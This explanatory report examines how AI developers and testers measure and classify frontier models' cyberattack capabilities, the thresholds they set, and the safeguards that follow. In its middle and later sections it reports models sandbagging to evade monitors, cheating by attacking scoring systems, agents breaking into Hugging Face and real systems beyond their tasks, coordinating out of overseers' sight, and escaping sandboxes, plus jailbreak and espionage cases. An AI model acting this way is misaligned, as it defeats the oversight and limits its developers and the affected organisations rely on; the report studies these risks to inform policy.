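The no-alert condition may also be the hardest one for current models to meet. Most other hacking skills improved in both companies' latest models, but evasion barely changed. On Irregular's short evasion tasks, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.8% and its predecessor 48.4%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. So a model could become much better at every other part of an intrusion and still not meet Meta's example because it kept setting off alarms. This is less reassuring for companies that don't have staff watching for alerts around the clock.

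Testers can also use a real system. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a copy of the institute's own research platform for security mistakes. They found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The copy was a more realistic target than a simulated range, but the staff knew the platform and worked alongside the models, so the exercise doesn't show what a model could have done from outside.

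Two tests of the same model against strong defences can seem to give conflicting results. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities didn't extend to "fully hardened targets", but OpenAI reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken control of the computer running it. In Irregular's browser test, the testers had switched off the protective layer that normally contains such an attack. The two findings are compatible if "fully hardened" means something stronger than "hardened", but neither company defines the difference. OpenAI's experts may also have elicited more of the model's abilities than Irregular's standard tests did.

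### Limited budgets and weak elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on how much computing the testers allow. They usually set a limit in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on AISI's two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. AISI's later tests of Mythos Preview allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

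Time limits have the same effect. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and 293 in six, according to figures that Meta quotes from OpenAI.

A small token budget can rank two models in the wrong order. With 10,000 tokens per attempt, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 35.4% of Cybench and its predecessor solved 42.5%, because the newer model spends longer reasoning before it acts. With a large budget, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% and its predecessor solved 65.4%. A developer that kept an old, small budget so that its results stayed comparable over time could conclude that its new model was less dangerous.

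The right budget depends on the threat. A fraudster might stop after spending $50 on a target, while a government could spend millions. Developers could publish scores at several budgets, along with the cost of each successful attack. That would suit Meta's framework particularly well, because its scenarios concern attacks that frontier AI makes much cheaper.

Elicitation is the wider effort to bring out the most a model can do. If testers do it badly, the results reflect their lack of skill rather than the model's ability. Meta commits to several good practices, including testing versions of the model that don't refuse harmful requests, building scaffolding suited to the task, and reading transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. Meta is also meant to increase the token budget until performance stops improving or the model has no room for more tokens.

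Muse Spark 1.1 may be more capable than its scores suggest. It used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs, in well under 10% of its CyberGym attempts. It succeeded in 73% of those attempts, compared with 57% of the others. Meta attributes the pattern to inconsistent use of tools rather than a lack of ability, though the model may have used the debugger mainly on easier tasks. An attacker might correct that inconsistency with a better prompt. Attackers also have months after a model's release to find such improvements, while testers may have only weeks before it.

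### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested might deliberately do badly, perhaps because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. This behaviour, called sandbagging, would make a dangerous model look safe. Meta's framework says the company takes into account that a model may recognise a test, but gives no rule for adjusting a score.

Models are getting better at working out their circumstances. On a Google DeepMind test of this ability, the original Muse Spark scored 29.3 and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 55.1. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment and found that it could name the institute and identify one of the operators. These results show that a model could recognise a test, but they don't show that it would change its behaviour as a result.

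Cheating can distort scores in the other direction. A model might find the flag in a file that the testers forgot to hide, or attack the scoring system instead of the target. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

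A good report would count cheating runs separately, rather than delete them, and describe what the model did. A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown that it can break into a system, even though it hasn't shown that it can write the exploit it was asked for. Meta keeps some tests away from the teams that train its models, which makes it less likely that a model has been trained on the questions.

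### From test scores to expected damage

Even a perfect test would measure only what an AI model can do, and the Frontier Model Forum lists how to estimate risk from test performance among its open questions. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has made one of the more developed attempts to answer it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack.

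Each risk model divides an attack into steps and estimates the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack causes. Experts then consider how an AI model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws, would change these estimates. The team also used language models to simulate additional experts. Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the range of estimates for each input to produce a range of possible damage.

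The basic calculation is simple:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × average loss

Suppose that an attack has three steps, with chances of success of 20%, 40% and 50%. The chance of completing all three is 4%. If an AI model raises the second step from 40% to 60%, the overall chance becomes 6%. The model might also attract more attackers and let each of them make more attempts. With invented figures for a single type of ransomware attack, the calculation looks like this:

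| Input | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% |
| Average loss per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $312 million |

In this example, damage triples even though no single input does. A CTF score is mainly evidence of the chance of success, which rises by half. Most of the increase in damage comes from the additional attackers and attempts, which depend on factors that hacking puzzles don't measure, such as the model's price, how well it refuses criminal requests and how many people want to commit the crime.

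The uncertainty in the inputs also multiplies. Suppose the experts are 90% confident that each of the three changed inputs is within a factor of two of their estimate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the damage runs from about $94 million, slightly less than the damage without the model, to just over $1 billion. The range should probably be wider, because experts who overestimate one input may well overestimate the others too.

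The average loss is also hard to estimate, because a few enormous attacks can dominate it. If one successful attack in a thousand turned into a $10 billion event on the scale of NotPetya, that would add $10 million to the average loss, tripling it to about $15 million. Safety frameworks mainly address these rare events, and too few have occurred to estimate their frequency with any confidence.

A method that relies on Cybench can't distinguish between two models that both score 100%, however different they are at writing exploits. Replacing Cybench with a harder test would help, but the experts would have to make new estimates, since a 40% score on FrontierCyber doesn't mean the same as 40% on Cybench. They also have little real-world evidence to calibrate those estimates, because nobody has yet matched models' test scores with the losses their users caused.

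Still, the method makes a developer's assumptions visible. If two experts reach very different totals, they can see whether they disagree about the model's abilities, the number of criminals or the cost of an attack. The method also shows why a limit on expected damage needs a stated level of confidence. With a limit of $500 million a year, the central estimate of $312 million is below the limit, but the same assumptions give about a one-in-four chance that the true figure exceeds it.

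## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

Whether a company decides that a model has crossed a damage limit depends on what the company has to prove. If there is a one-in-four chance that the model is over the limit, a company that must show it is over before acting doesn't have enough evidence to act, while a company that must show it is under has to treat it as over. Developers have used both standards in cyber decisions, and Google DeepMind also has an alert meant to trigger earlier.

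### Proof, doubt and early warning

Demonstrating that a model has the ability is the most demanding standard. It is also the hardest to dispute, because an exploit either works or doesn't. But a developer that waits for a demonstration may be slow to act, since a model can have an ability for months before testers get it to show it.

The more cautious standard is to treat a model as over the threshold whenever the developer cannot rule it out. This catches many more models, because ruling out an ability is difficult even when the results look reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges set by Irregular, the outside security firm. A model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 5% of the time:

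(1 − 0.35)^7 ≈ 0.05

Seven failures can't rule out a fairly high success rate. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on capability, because better prompts, extra training or longer attempts might improve them. OpenAI also found that Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade the company's monitors, could underperform on purpose without being detected. A low score is weaker evidence of low capability if testers can't tell whether the model held back.

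The drawback of "cannot rule out" is that it could describe either a model that has nearly met the definition or one whose developer ran too few tests to know.

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is a lower level that a model should reach before the real one. According to Google's framework, it should flag that a model may cross the real threshold before the company next does a full assessment. The right position for the alarm therefore depends on how fast models are improving and how long the company waits between assessments. Suppose the real threshold corresponded to tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the length of task that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, and Google did a full assessment every six months. The alarm would have to go off at about 16.5 hours:

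40 ÷ 2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 16.5

If the doubling time fell to three months, the alert would have to trigger at 10 hours. Google says it may move its alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the real threshold and draws up a response plan. If Google decides that the model is still far from the real threshold and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert threshold was badly placed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Google is correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenient alert.

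### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

METR notes that a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff at OpenAI approves the threat scenarios behind each threshold. The group also reviews test results and makes recommendations. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or an appointee of the chief executive makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

Google leaves the approval of a release to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. Meta's 2025 framework relied on senior managers advised by experts. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

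In each case, the company that wants to release the model also judges how dangerous it is. Outsiders can read the reports that companies publish with their models, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Google says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Under that wording, Google decides whether its safeguards have dealt with the risk.

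A finding that a model has crossed a threshold is easier to check than a finding that it hasn't. OpenAI did not name the products that Astra broke into because some users might not yet have a patch, but their makers received the details and could confirm them. A negative finding depends on how hard the testers tried, which is much harder to verify from a published score. Companies also have less reason to exaggerate a model's danger than to understate it, although an alarming rating can be good publicity for a security product.

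Outside testers help with both kinds of finding, but they usually depend on the developer for access and for a version of the model without its safeguards.

### OpenAI's first models at the High level

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning and testing "as though each new model could reach" the High level for cybersecurity. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialized for programming, in February 2026. OpenAI said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from end to end, but was taking precautions because it could not rule this out.

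GPT-5.4 Thinking followed on 5 March. The *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes it as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level.

By September, OpenAI had retired the two tests it used to assess High capability because the latest models had saturated them. It now relies on harder tests aimed at the Critical level. The harder tests make sense for its strongest models, but they may give little evidence of whether a small, cheap model has just reached High.

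### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro both reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it, according to its February 2026 model card, so Google tested the model further and concluded that it was still below the cyber threshold itself.

An alert that every new model triggers no longer helps to distinguish between them. It is still useful because it leads Google to run extra tests each time, but the decision about whether a model has crossed the threshold now depends entirely on those tests.

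Anthropic's April decision about releasing Mythos was not based on a threshold. Anthropic said that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. That ability would be strong grounds for placing Mythos at OpenAI's Critical level, almost five months before OpenAI put any model there. Astra was the first model OpenAI called Critical under its own framework, but another company's model may have had similar abilities earlier. Without a classification of Mythos, outsiders can't compare the two directly.

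In July, Meta also concluded that it could not rule out that a model, Muse Spark 1.1, had reached its high threshold before safeguards were applied. The model had completed only one multi-stage attack, which was weak evidence compared with other findings that summer, but one can be enough under Meta's rules. Meta's "high" and OpenAI's "High" are different levels, so the shared label doesn't mean that the models had similar abilities.

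### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI had been running internal evaluations of Astra "over the past few days" when it concluded, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It published that conclusion the next day in its first announcement about the model. It said it would bring in government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

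On 1 September, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it released the model and published the evidence.

The most important tests closely followed the wording of the threshold, which requires a model to develop exploits "without human intervention". OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and some common research tools. It could also divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself acting as assistants.

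Astra took control of a computer through a browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to attack the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The browser mistake shows how easily testers can base a classification on a weaker target than they intended. OpenAI corrected the mistake, which makes the final result more convincing. Access to source code is a smaller concern, because attackers can also read the code of many widely used programs, though not of closed commercial products.

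Two targets fall short of the "many hardened real-world critical systems" that the definition requires. Irregular's results help to fill the gap, because its testers saw Astra exploit unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular judged that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's case therefore combines its own evidence that Astra could defeat strong defences with Irregular's evidence that it could attack many kinds of system. Neither set of tests covered the whole definition, so concluding from the two together that Astra meets it is a judgment, though a reasonable one.

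### The November classifications

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work, to a small group of approved customers on 5 November. It rated the model Critical, up from High for the previous model in that line, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) cites one of OpenAI's comparisons, in which GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166.

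OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI determined that both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Within 11 weeks, an ability that OpenAI first attributed to its most powerful model had therefore appeared in a cheaper one.

Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test relevant to the other half of the Critical definition, which covers end-to-end attacks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had been through a security review. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

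EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every time. This is good evidence that OpenAI's boundary between High and Critical reflects a real difference in ability.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result makes it much more plausible that GPT-6.2 Astra meets both halves of the definition, but it does not settle whether the model could defeat a well-defended company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded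 by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Finding on cyber | Basis for the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3 Codex | Treated as High | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Above Google's alert level, below its threshold | Further tests after the alarm |
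| April | Mythos Preview | No formal classification | Anthropic's judgment about release |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Possibly high, before safeguards | Meta could not rule it out |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Demonstrated exploits and expert judgment |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | OpenAI's tests |
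| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical | OpenAI's tests |

### What Critical means without a catastrophe

OpenAI wrote the Critical level with a catastrophe in mind, but no such catastrophe had followed by early December. One explanation is that the threshold depends on what a model can do, and the safeguards have prevented a catastrophe.

The framework's wording supports this reading. METR quotes it as saying that Critical capabilities present "a meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat, and such a risk can exist for years without producing a disaster. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so most users have never used the version that the testers did.

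The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence in any case, because so little time has passed. Astra had been available for 94 days by 6 December. Even if its release had created a 50% chance of a catastrophe within a year, the chance of getting through the first 94 days without one would have been about 84%, assuming the risk was constant:

0.5^(94 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.84

The opposite explanation is that OpenAI set the threshold too low or measured its models badly. OpenAI says it fears a model that finds and executes exploits "for all software", and Astra's published successes fall far short of that. OpenAI also wrote that it expected Critical dangers to be rare, yet it has already given the rating to four models, including a relatively cheap one. If every new model is rated Critical, readers can no longer use the rating to tell which models are exceptionally dangerous.

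But a threshold has to be lower than the catastrophe to leave time for safeguards. Several models may have reached this one quickly because progress was fast, rather than because the threshold was trivial. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy suggests that the threshold was not trivial as recently as the summer.

The claim about ability therefore has better support than the claim that safeguards prevented a catastrophe. If nobody capable of causing one tried to use Astra, those three months would have passed without a catastrophe even with weaker safeguards. OpenAI could give better evidence by publishing how many serious attempts it blocked and how far each one got. The release of an open-weight model with similar abilities would be a more worrying test, because attackers could use it without any safeguards.

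### The EU's demand for an unreached tier

Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice requires at least one tier "that has not been reached by the model", which creates a practical problem for a company whose model reaches the top tier.

The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is almost identical to Critical. Now that several models have reached Critical, OpenAI needs either to add a higher tier or to explain why a model could reach Critical without also reaching the framework's highest tier.

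Google can comply with this rule more easily because it has only one cyber threshold and says its models have stayed below it. Vague thresholds also make compliance easier, because a company can treat a tier as unreached for longer if outsiders can't tell where it begins. The Code's requirement that tiers be measurable should limit this.

The rule is useful because, without a higher tier, a framework would put a model that can exploit a few hardened products in the same category as one that can exploit nearly all of them. Developers would also have no agreed point at which a more capable model needs stronger safeguards.

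However, a company could comply by inventing a tier so extreme that no model will reach it for years, such as the ability to disable every bank in Europe at once. It could also wait for its latest model's results and set the new tier just above them. A better tier would describe the next dangerous step and include a test for it.

The existing results suggest some candidate tests. A model might have to take over a network while a human security team tries to stop it, which neither Zero Energy nor AISI's earlier ranges required. Or it might have to develop exploits for most of the products on a fixed list, which would replace the undefined word "many". The developer should choose the list and the pass mark before it tests the model.

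### An espionage campaign below the thresholds

Real attacks provide another check on where developers have set their thresholds. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and said the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

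People left most of the work in each intrusion to Claude and made perhaps four to six important decisions themselves, such as whether to move from one phase to the next. Claude sometimes reported logins that did not work or described public information as secret.

This campaign would not have met California's definition of catastrophic risk, because people supervised it and it showed no sign of causing a billion dollars in damage. Meta's 2025 wording would also have excluded it, because it was not fully automated. Meta's 2026 wording fits the division of labour between people and Claude much better, because Claude was plainly a material factor. But that wording also requires casualties or significant financial loss, and the harm from stolen government secrets is difficult to express as either.

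OpenAI's High level is probably the closest match, as it covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations. If one team of hackers could attack 30 organisations while AI did most of the work, some bottleneck had evidently been removed. OpenAI first treated one of its own models as High about five months after Anthropic detected the campaign. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was late, since Claude is a different company's model, but it suggests that a model can be very useful to skilled attackers before a developer's tests put it at a high level.

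Developers could reply that their thresholds are for catastrophes, and that this was a serious but ordinary case of espionage. They handle such cases by banning accounts and sharing information with victims. That reply is reasonable as long as nobody takes "below the threshold" to mean that a model is of little use to attackers.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. No criminal or government had asked them to. METR found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

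In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four similar cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

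AISI also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents, which occurred while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. It has since changed the security of its test environment.

Thresholds written for malicious users fit these events poorly. An uplift threshold compares what an attacker can do with and without the model, but here there was no attacker to help. A cost threshold is hard to apply for the same reason, since nobody was trying to pay for a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's Critical level mentions "a high level desired goal", and the agents had been given a goal, but it did not include attacking Hugging Face.

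| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the attack? | A suspected state group | Nobody outside the test |
| Where did the model run? | In a product available to customers | In the developer's own test |
| Can testers measure uplift? | Yes, by comparing hackers with and without the model | No, because there was no attacker to compare |
| Was the AI unsupervised, as California's cyber clause requires? | No | Probably |
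| Is the known damage anywhere near $1 billion? | No | No |

California's law handles the second kind of event unusually well. Its list covers cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, a condition that excludes most human hackers who use AI but not an AI system that attacks someone without being asked. The list also covers models that escape their developer's control. The Hugging Face break-in could fit either entry, and only the small amount of known damage clearly keeps it outside the definition.

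Where these incidents happened also matters, because both frameworks tie some requirements to a model's release. Google treats its cyber threshold as a misuse threshold, so it requires an assessment of deployment safeguards only before a model's external release, "not internal deployment or further development". OpenAI's framework requires security controls while a High model is under development, but requires the full safeguards only before release. The full safeguards apply during development only if a model reaches Critical, and no OpenAI model had that rating at the time of the Hugging Face incident.

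OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in, which implies that they were not in place during the test. Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to find out whether it has crossed any capability threshold, so the model may be most dangerous while they are testing it.

### Adding the model's own behaviour to the assessment

OpenAI responded by assessing Astra's safeguards against two routes to severe harm: a malicious user, and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. The second route applies inside the company as well as after release. The definition of Critical stayed the same, so the change affects what OpenAI must prevent, not how it decides that a model is Critical.

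OpenAI also tests whether models can break out of software like the tools it uses internally. Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets in one such test, while GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one. The targets are only the first layer of protection, but the same ability could help a criminal or let a misbehaving model escape. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained that model to stay "within the scope that researchers set".

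Google had already created a separate level for this danger in April. A model reaches it if it is good enough at understanding its situation and avoiding basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The definition therefore includes a cautious standard of proof. Once a model reaches this level, Google regularly assesses it, including for risky internal uses, which the cyber threshold doesn't require. But the level measures stealth and awareness rather than hacking, and a model could cause a serious break-in without hiding anything, as Anthropic's models apparently did.

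A more complete approach would consider a model's tendency to attack without permission as well as its ability to succeed. Even a small tendency matters when a company runs a model many times. If a model attempted an unauthorised break-in once in every 100,000 runs, a million runs would produce about ten attempts. The EU's Code would allow this, since its tiers can cover "model propensities" as well as capabilities.

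A model's tendencies are harder to measure than its abilities, as two sets of tests on Astra show. In OpenAI's simulation of the conditions behind the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the outside code and services that programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because the scenarios differed. Before AISI's report, OpenAI had revised its system card to warn that the absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

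## What developers must do once a threshold is crossed

OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, the highest level in its framework. The rating determines which safeguards a model needs, so it doesn't by itself prevent a release. Google DeepMind and Meta also allow release at their highest cyber levels if the safeguards are good enough. Whether a model can be released therefore depends largely on each company's standard for safeguards.

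### The duties at each level

| Company and level | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | The same standard | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model |
| Meta, high | Safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | Tighter control over access to the model's weights |
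| Meta, critical | The same standard | Development continues only if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels" |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | A safety case, and a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable | Protection of the weights at a recommended level |

OpenAI's requirements for its two levels differ mainly in timing. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is deployed. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage at that stage if somebody stole it or it broke out of a test. OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently". According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards as well as one on the model's abilities.

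Meta's labels became much softer between 2025 and 2026. The heading for its critical level changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the heading for its high level changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The rules changed less, because the 2025 framework already let Meta resume work or release a model once it had reduced the risk. But under that framework Meta would pause while it investigated, and it can now continue if it already has adequate safeguards.

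The 2026 critical level is also broader in that it includes models that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe while Meta is still developing them, for example during training. Meta admits that the security such a model needs would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because researchers need access to a model to work on it. "Develop with mitigations" may therefore mean stopping development in practice. Meta should also clarify which standard applies, since the standard is "acceptable levels" of risk in its table but "moderate or lower" in the explanation below it.

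Google requires a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. For a cyber model, the argument might be that filters stop most harmful requests, monitoring catches most of the rest, and the few remaining attacks would do limited damage. Reviewers can challenge each step separately. Google also considers how widely it will release the model and how often people have misused similar ones, but it sets no maximum for the remaining risk.

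### Protecting the weights

Filters and monitoring don't help if someone steals a model's weights, because the thief can run the model without them. Google recommends "security level 2+" for models that reach its cyber threshold. This level is based on the second of five defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. These include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour.

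Google recommends security level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and level 4 for those that can fully automate it. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a powerful hacking model, but considers higher security "likely not warranted" for cyber. It reasons that defenders could automate their own work, society could adapt to the theft, and stricter security would slow innovation.

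This argument is weaker for software that gets fixes slowly. Adaptation also depends on people knowing they need to adapt, and a state that stole a model would probably keep the theft quiet. Google could fairly reply that defenders must prepare for such models anyway, because other developers will soon build them. But defenders' need to hurry doesn't give Google a reason to accept a theft.

### Filters for skills that both sides use

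Defenders ask the same questions about hacking as attackers, so a developer can't prevent cyberattacks by blocking them all. When Anthropic made its Fable 5 model available again worldwide, it sorted cyber requests into four groups to address this problem. It decides what to block using classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor use of the main model.

| Group | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
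|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Practice break-ins, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

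High-risk dual use is the hardest group to handle. Suppose two people ask a model to test whether they can break into a hospital's server. One works for the hospital and the other wants a ransom, but their requests could be identical. A filter can't determine from the words alone who they are or whether the hospital gave permission.

Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The cost can be high because most people who ask about security aren't criminals. Suppose a model receives a million cyber requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious:

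| Filter | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin: catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others | 950 | 19,980 |
| Wide margin: catches 99% and wrongly blocks 10% | 990 | 99,900 |

The wide margin stops 40 more malicious requests but also blocks almost 80,000 more legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile if one of the 40 could shut down a power grid, but not if all 40 would cause only minor nuisances.

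Monitoring an account's activity over a week can reveal a pattern that a filter misses when an attacker makes each request look innocent. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, although criminals can use stolen identities. Meta's framework lists both measures, along with strict limits on how many requests a customer can make.

Meta's example standard for its biological safeguards is at least 80% safe responses or refusals on one set of dangerous questions, and 40% when people try to bypass the safeguards. Meta gives no equivalent for cyber, where a single refusal rate would be less useful because a model could reach it by also refusing defenders. A better standard would set separate limits on malicious requests that get through and legitimate requests that the safeguards block.

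Anthropic's cyber filters don't cover scams that involve no malware. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the topics outside the filters' scope, but it doesn't say whether fraud is one of them.

### Rating a failure of the filters

People also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers could discover it. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it.

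A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is always CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed publicly in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but one that let a model find it today would be CJS-0 because every security scanner can already detect it.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it could leave a weak filter unnoticed. A method that gets a model to look for an old flaw when it should have refused might also work for a new one. The breadth score is meant to capture that danger, but Anthropic stops scoring when the gain is zero. Testers should at least try the method on harder tasks before they call it harmless.

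### Giving defenders a head start

If a filter can't tell defenders from attackers, a developer can check users' identities before giving them access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and that paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days.

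The standard version of Astra refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI initially let only a group of testers use Astra for such work and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some businesses and government agencies from doing legitimate defensive work, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

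Meta has a similar plan for models that reach its cyber threshold. It would study whether the new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and consider giving early access to major software makers, widely used open-source projects and security services.

A developer has to decide how many defenders to admit. A small programme leaves out many organisations that need help, while a large one gives attackers more accounts to steal. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organisations and more than 99% with 5,000:

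1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.05

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.99

A leaked account is much less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can close it. A large access programme can therefore be reasonable if the developer monitors how approved customers use the model and can cut them off quickly.

Early access also helps only if defenders can act on what they find. Open-source maintainers already have a long backlog of reported flaws, so helping them find more may do less good than paying someone to clear the backlog.

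### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

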